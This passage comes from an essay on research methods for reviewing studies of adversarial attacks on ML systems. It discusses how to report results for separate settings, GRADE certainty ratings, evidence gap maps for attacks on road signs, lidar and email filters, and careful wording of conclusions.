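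The cost of a successful attack matters even more. If it is ten times the cost of an ordinary error and every attack succeeds, the limit rises from 0.95 to about 8.7 points. Raff and colleagues accept that the two costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for instance when a fraudster moves stolen money abroad.

The weakest part of Raff and colleagues' argument is the value of p, which they set close to zero for white-box attacks based on their own judgement. They suggest that such attacks are absent from the records because the attacks are difficult, but it could also be that nobody noticed or reported them. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other products, and advise other companies to include robustness in their long-term plans. They also defend laboratory attacks as basic research into what models learn, but deny that such research by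 itself makes deployed systems safer.

### Separate results for each setting

Reviewers can avoid the pooling error by reporting digital, simulated, physical, system-level and deployed-system results separately. Even two physical tests may be too different to average. Yan and colleagues tested at up to 1.5 metres, and Hartnett and colleagues at about 120 metres. A mean of their results would not be accurate for either distance.

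Reviewers can still compare digital and real-world results, preferably within the same study. Suppose three studies each test one pattern on the same model, first as a file and then in front of a camera. If the success rates fall from 90% to 50%, from 80% to 45% and from 95% to 40%, the average drop is about 43 percentage points.

Reviewers should report the average for each setting alongside the strongest attack and its number of independent trials, because the highest result from many small samples may be high by chance.

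### Rating the certainty of the evidence

Medical reviewers often use a system called GRADE to rate how certain they are of a result. It has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers lower the rating if they find serious problems of five kinds. All five also occur in research on attacks:

| Reason to lower the rating | Example from attack research |
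|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Tests on real robots had no harmless patch for comparison |
| Inconsistency | Patches seen from the air worked in one experiment and failed in another |
| Indirectness | Researchers tested production cars at five miles per hour |
| Imprecision | The same test covered only four car models |
| Publication bias | Researchers do not register trials in advance, so failures can disappear |

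Differences between studies should lower the rating only if nothing explains them. Distance, for example, may explain much of the conflict between the aerial test results.

GRADE divides indirectness into differences in the people studied, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. For attacks, the equivalents are the target, the attack, the control and the measured outcome. A digital test of an academic detector differs from a real attack on a car in at least the target and the outcome.

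The certainty rating depends on the question. Ninety sound digital studies could give high certainty that someone can fool a detector with an altered file, but they would give very low certainty about how often an attack would make a car run a stop sign.

Wang and colleagues' tests of commercial cars are much closer to that second question. Reviewers who start at high certainty could lower the rating one level for indirectness, because the cars drove slowly in a car park. They could lower it another level, to low certainty, for imprecision, because only two of the models recognised stop signs. GRADE has no standard starting level for experiments of this kind, so reviewers should choose one in the protocol and explain every reduction.

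### A map that shows the empty cells

An evidence gap map is a grid with a cell for every combination of attack and test, including those that nobody has studied. It therefore shows the missing tests, which a table of results leaves out.

The sample map below covers eight studies: two by Wang and colleagues (2023 and 2024) and one each by Du, Hartnett, Shrestha, Cheng, Yang and Nasr and their colleagues. It leaves out digital and simulated tests of a model alone, which are rarely missing.

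| Attacker's goal | Real sensor, model's output scored | Whole system scored, outside a product | Product in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a road sign | 2 studies, probably with shared recordings | 1 study, simulated car | 1 study, 6 of 90 drives |
| Make a false road sign appear | 1 study | **None** | **None** |
| Hide a vehicle from an aerial camera | 3 studies, conflicting results | **None** | **None** |
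| Hide a car from lidar | 1 demonstration, no success rate | **None** | **None** |
| Make a robot fail its task | **None** | 1 study, real robot | **None** |
| Get malware past an email filter | Not applicable | **None** | 1 file, delivered |

"None" means only that none of these eight studies ran the test. In a full review, it would mean that the search found no such study, so its reliability would depend on the quality of the search. "Not applicable" marks a combination that makes no sense, such as a camera test of an email filter.

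An empty cell is not evidence of safety, because an untested attack could have any success rate from 0% to 100%. Even an attack that fails in all of 20 independent trials could have a true success rate of about 14%. The lack of tests with false road signs matters especially because memorisation may make such attacks easier. A review that pooled the available tests on cars would cover only hiding attacks.

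The number of studies in a cell does not show how good they are. A map should therefore also give the GRADE rating for each cell, for example by colour, and link to the studies.

### Conclusions that name the setting

A review can do all this and still mislead readers with the wording of its conclusion. In the invented review from the beginning, "adversarial attacks succeed in 85.5% of cases" would be misleading. A better conclusion would be: "Attacks succeeded on average 90% of the time in 90 digital tests and 45% of the time in ten physical tests. No study measured whether a vehicle failed to stop." If the digital tests were white-box, the conclusion should include that too.

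Reviews should describe gaps in the evidence just as carefully. "The search found no tests of false signs on production cars" is clearer than "There is no evidence that false signs affect production cars," which could mean that researchers tried and failed or that nobody tried. The abstract should make the same distinctions, because later reviewers and risk assessors may copy the number from it.
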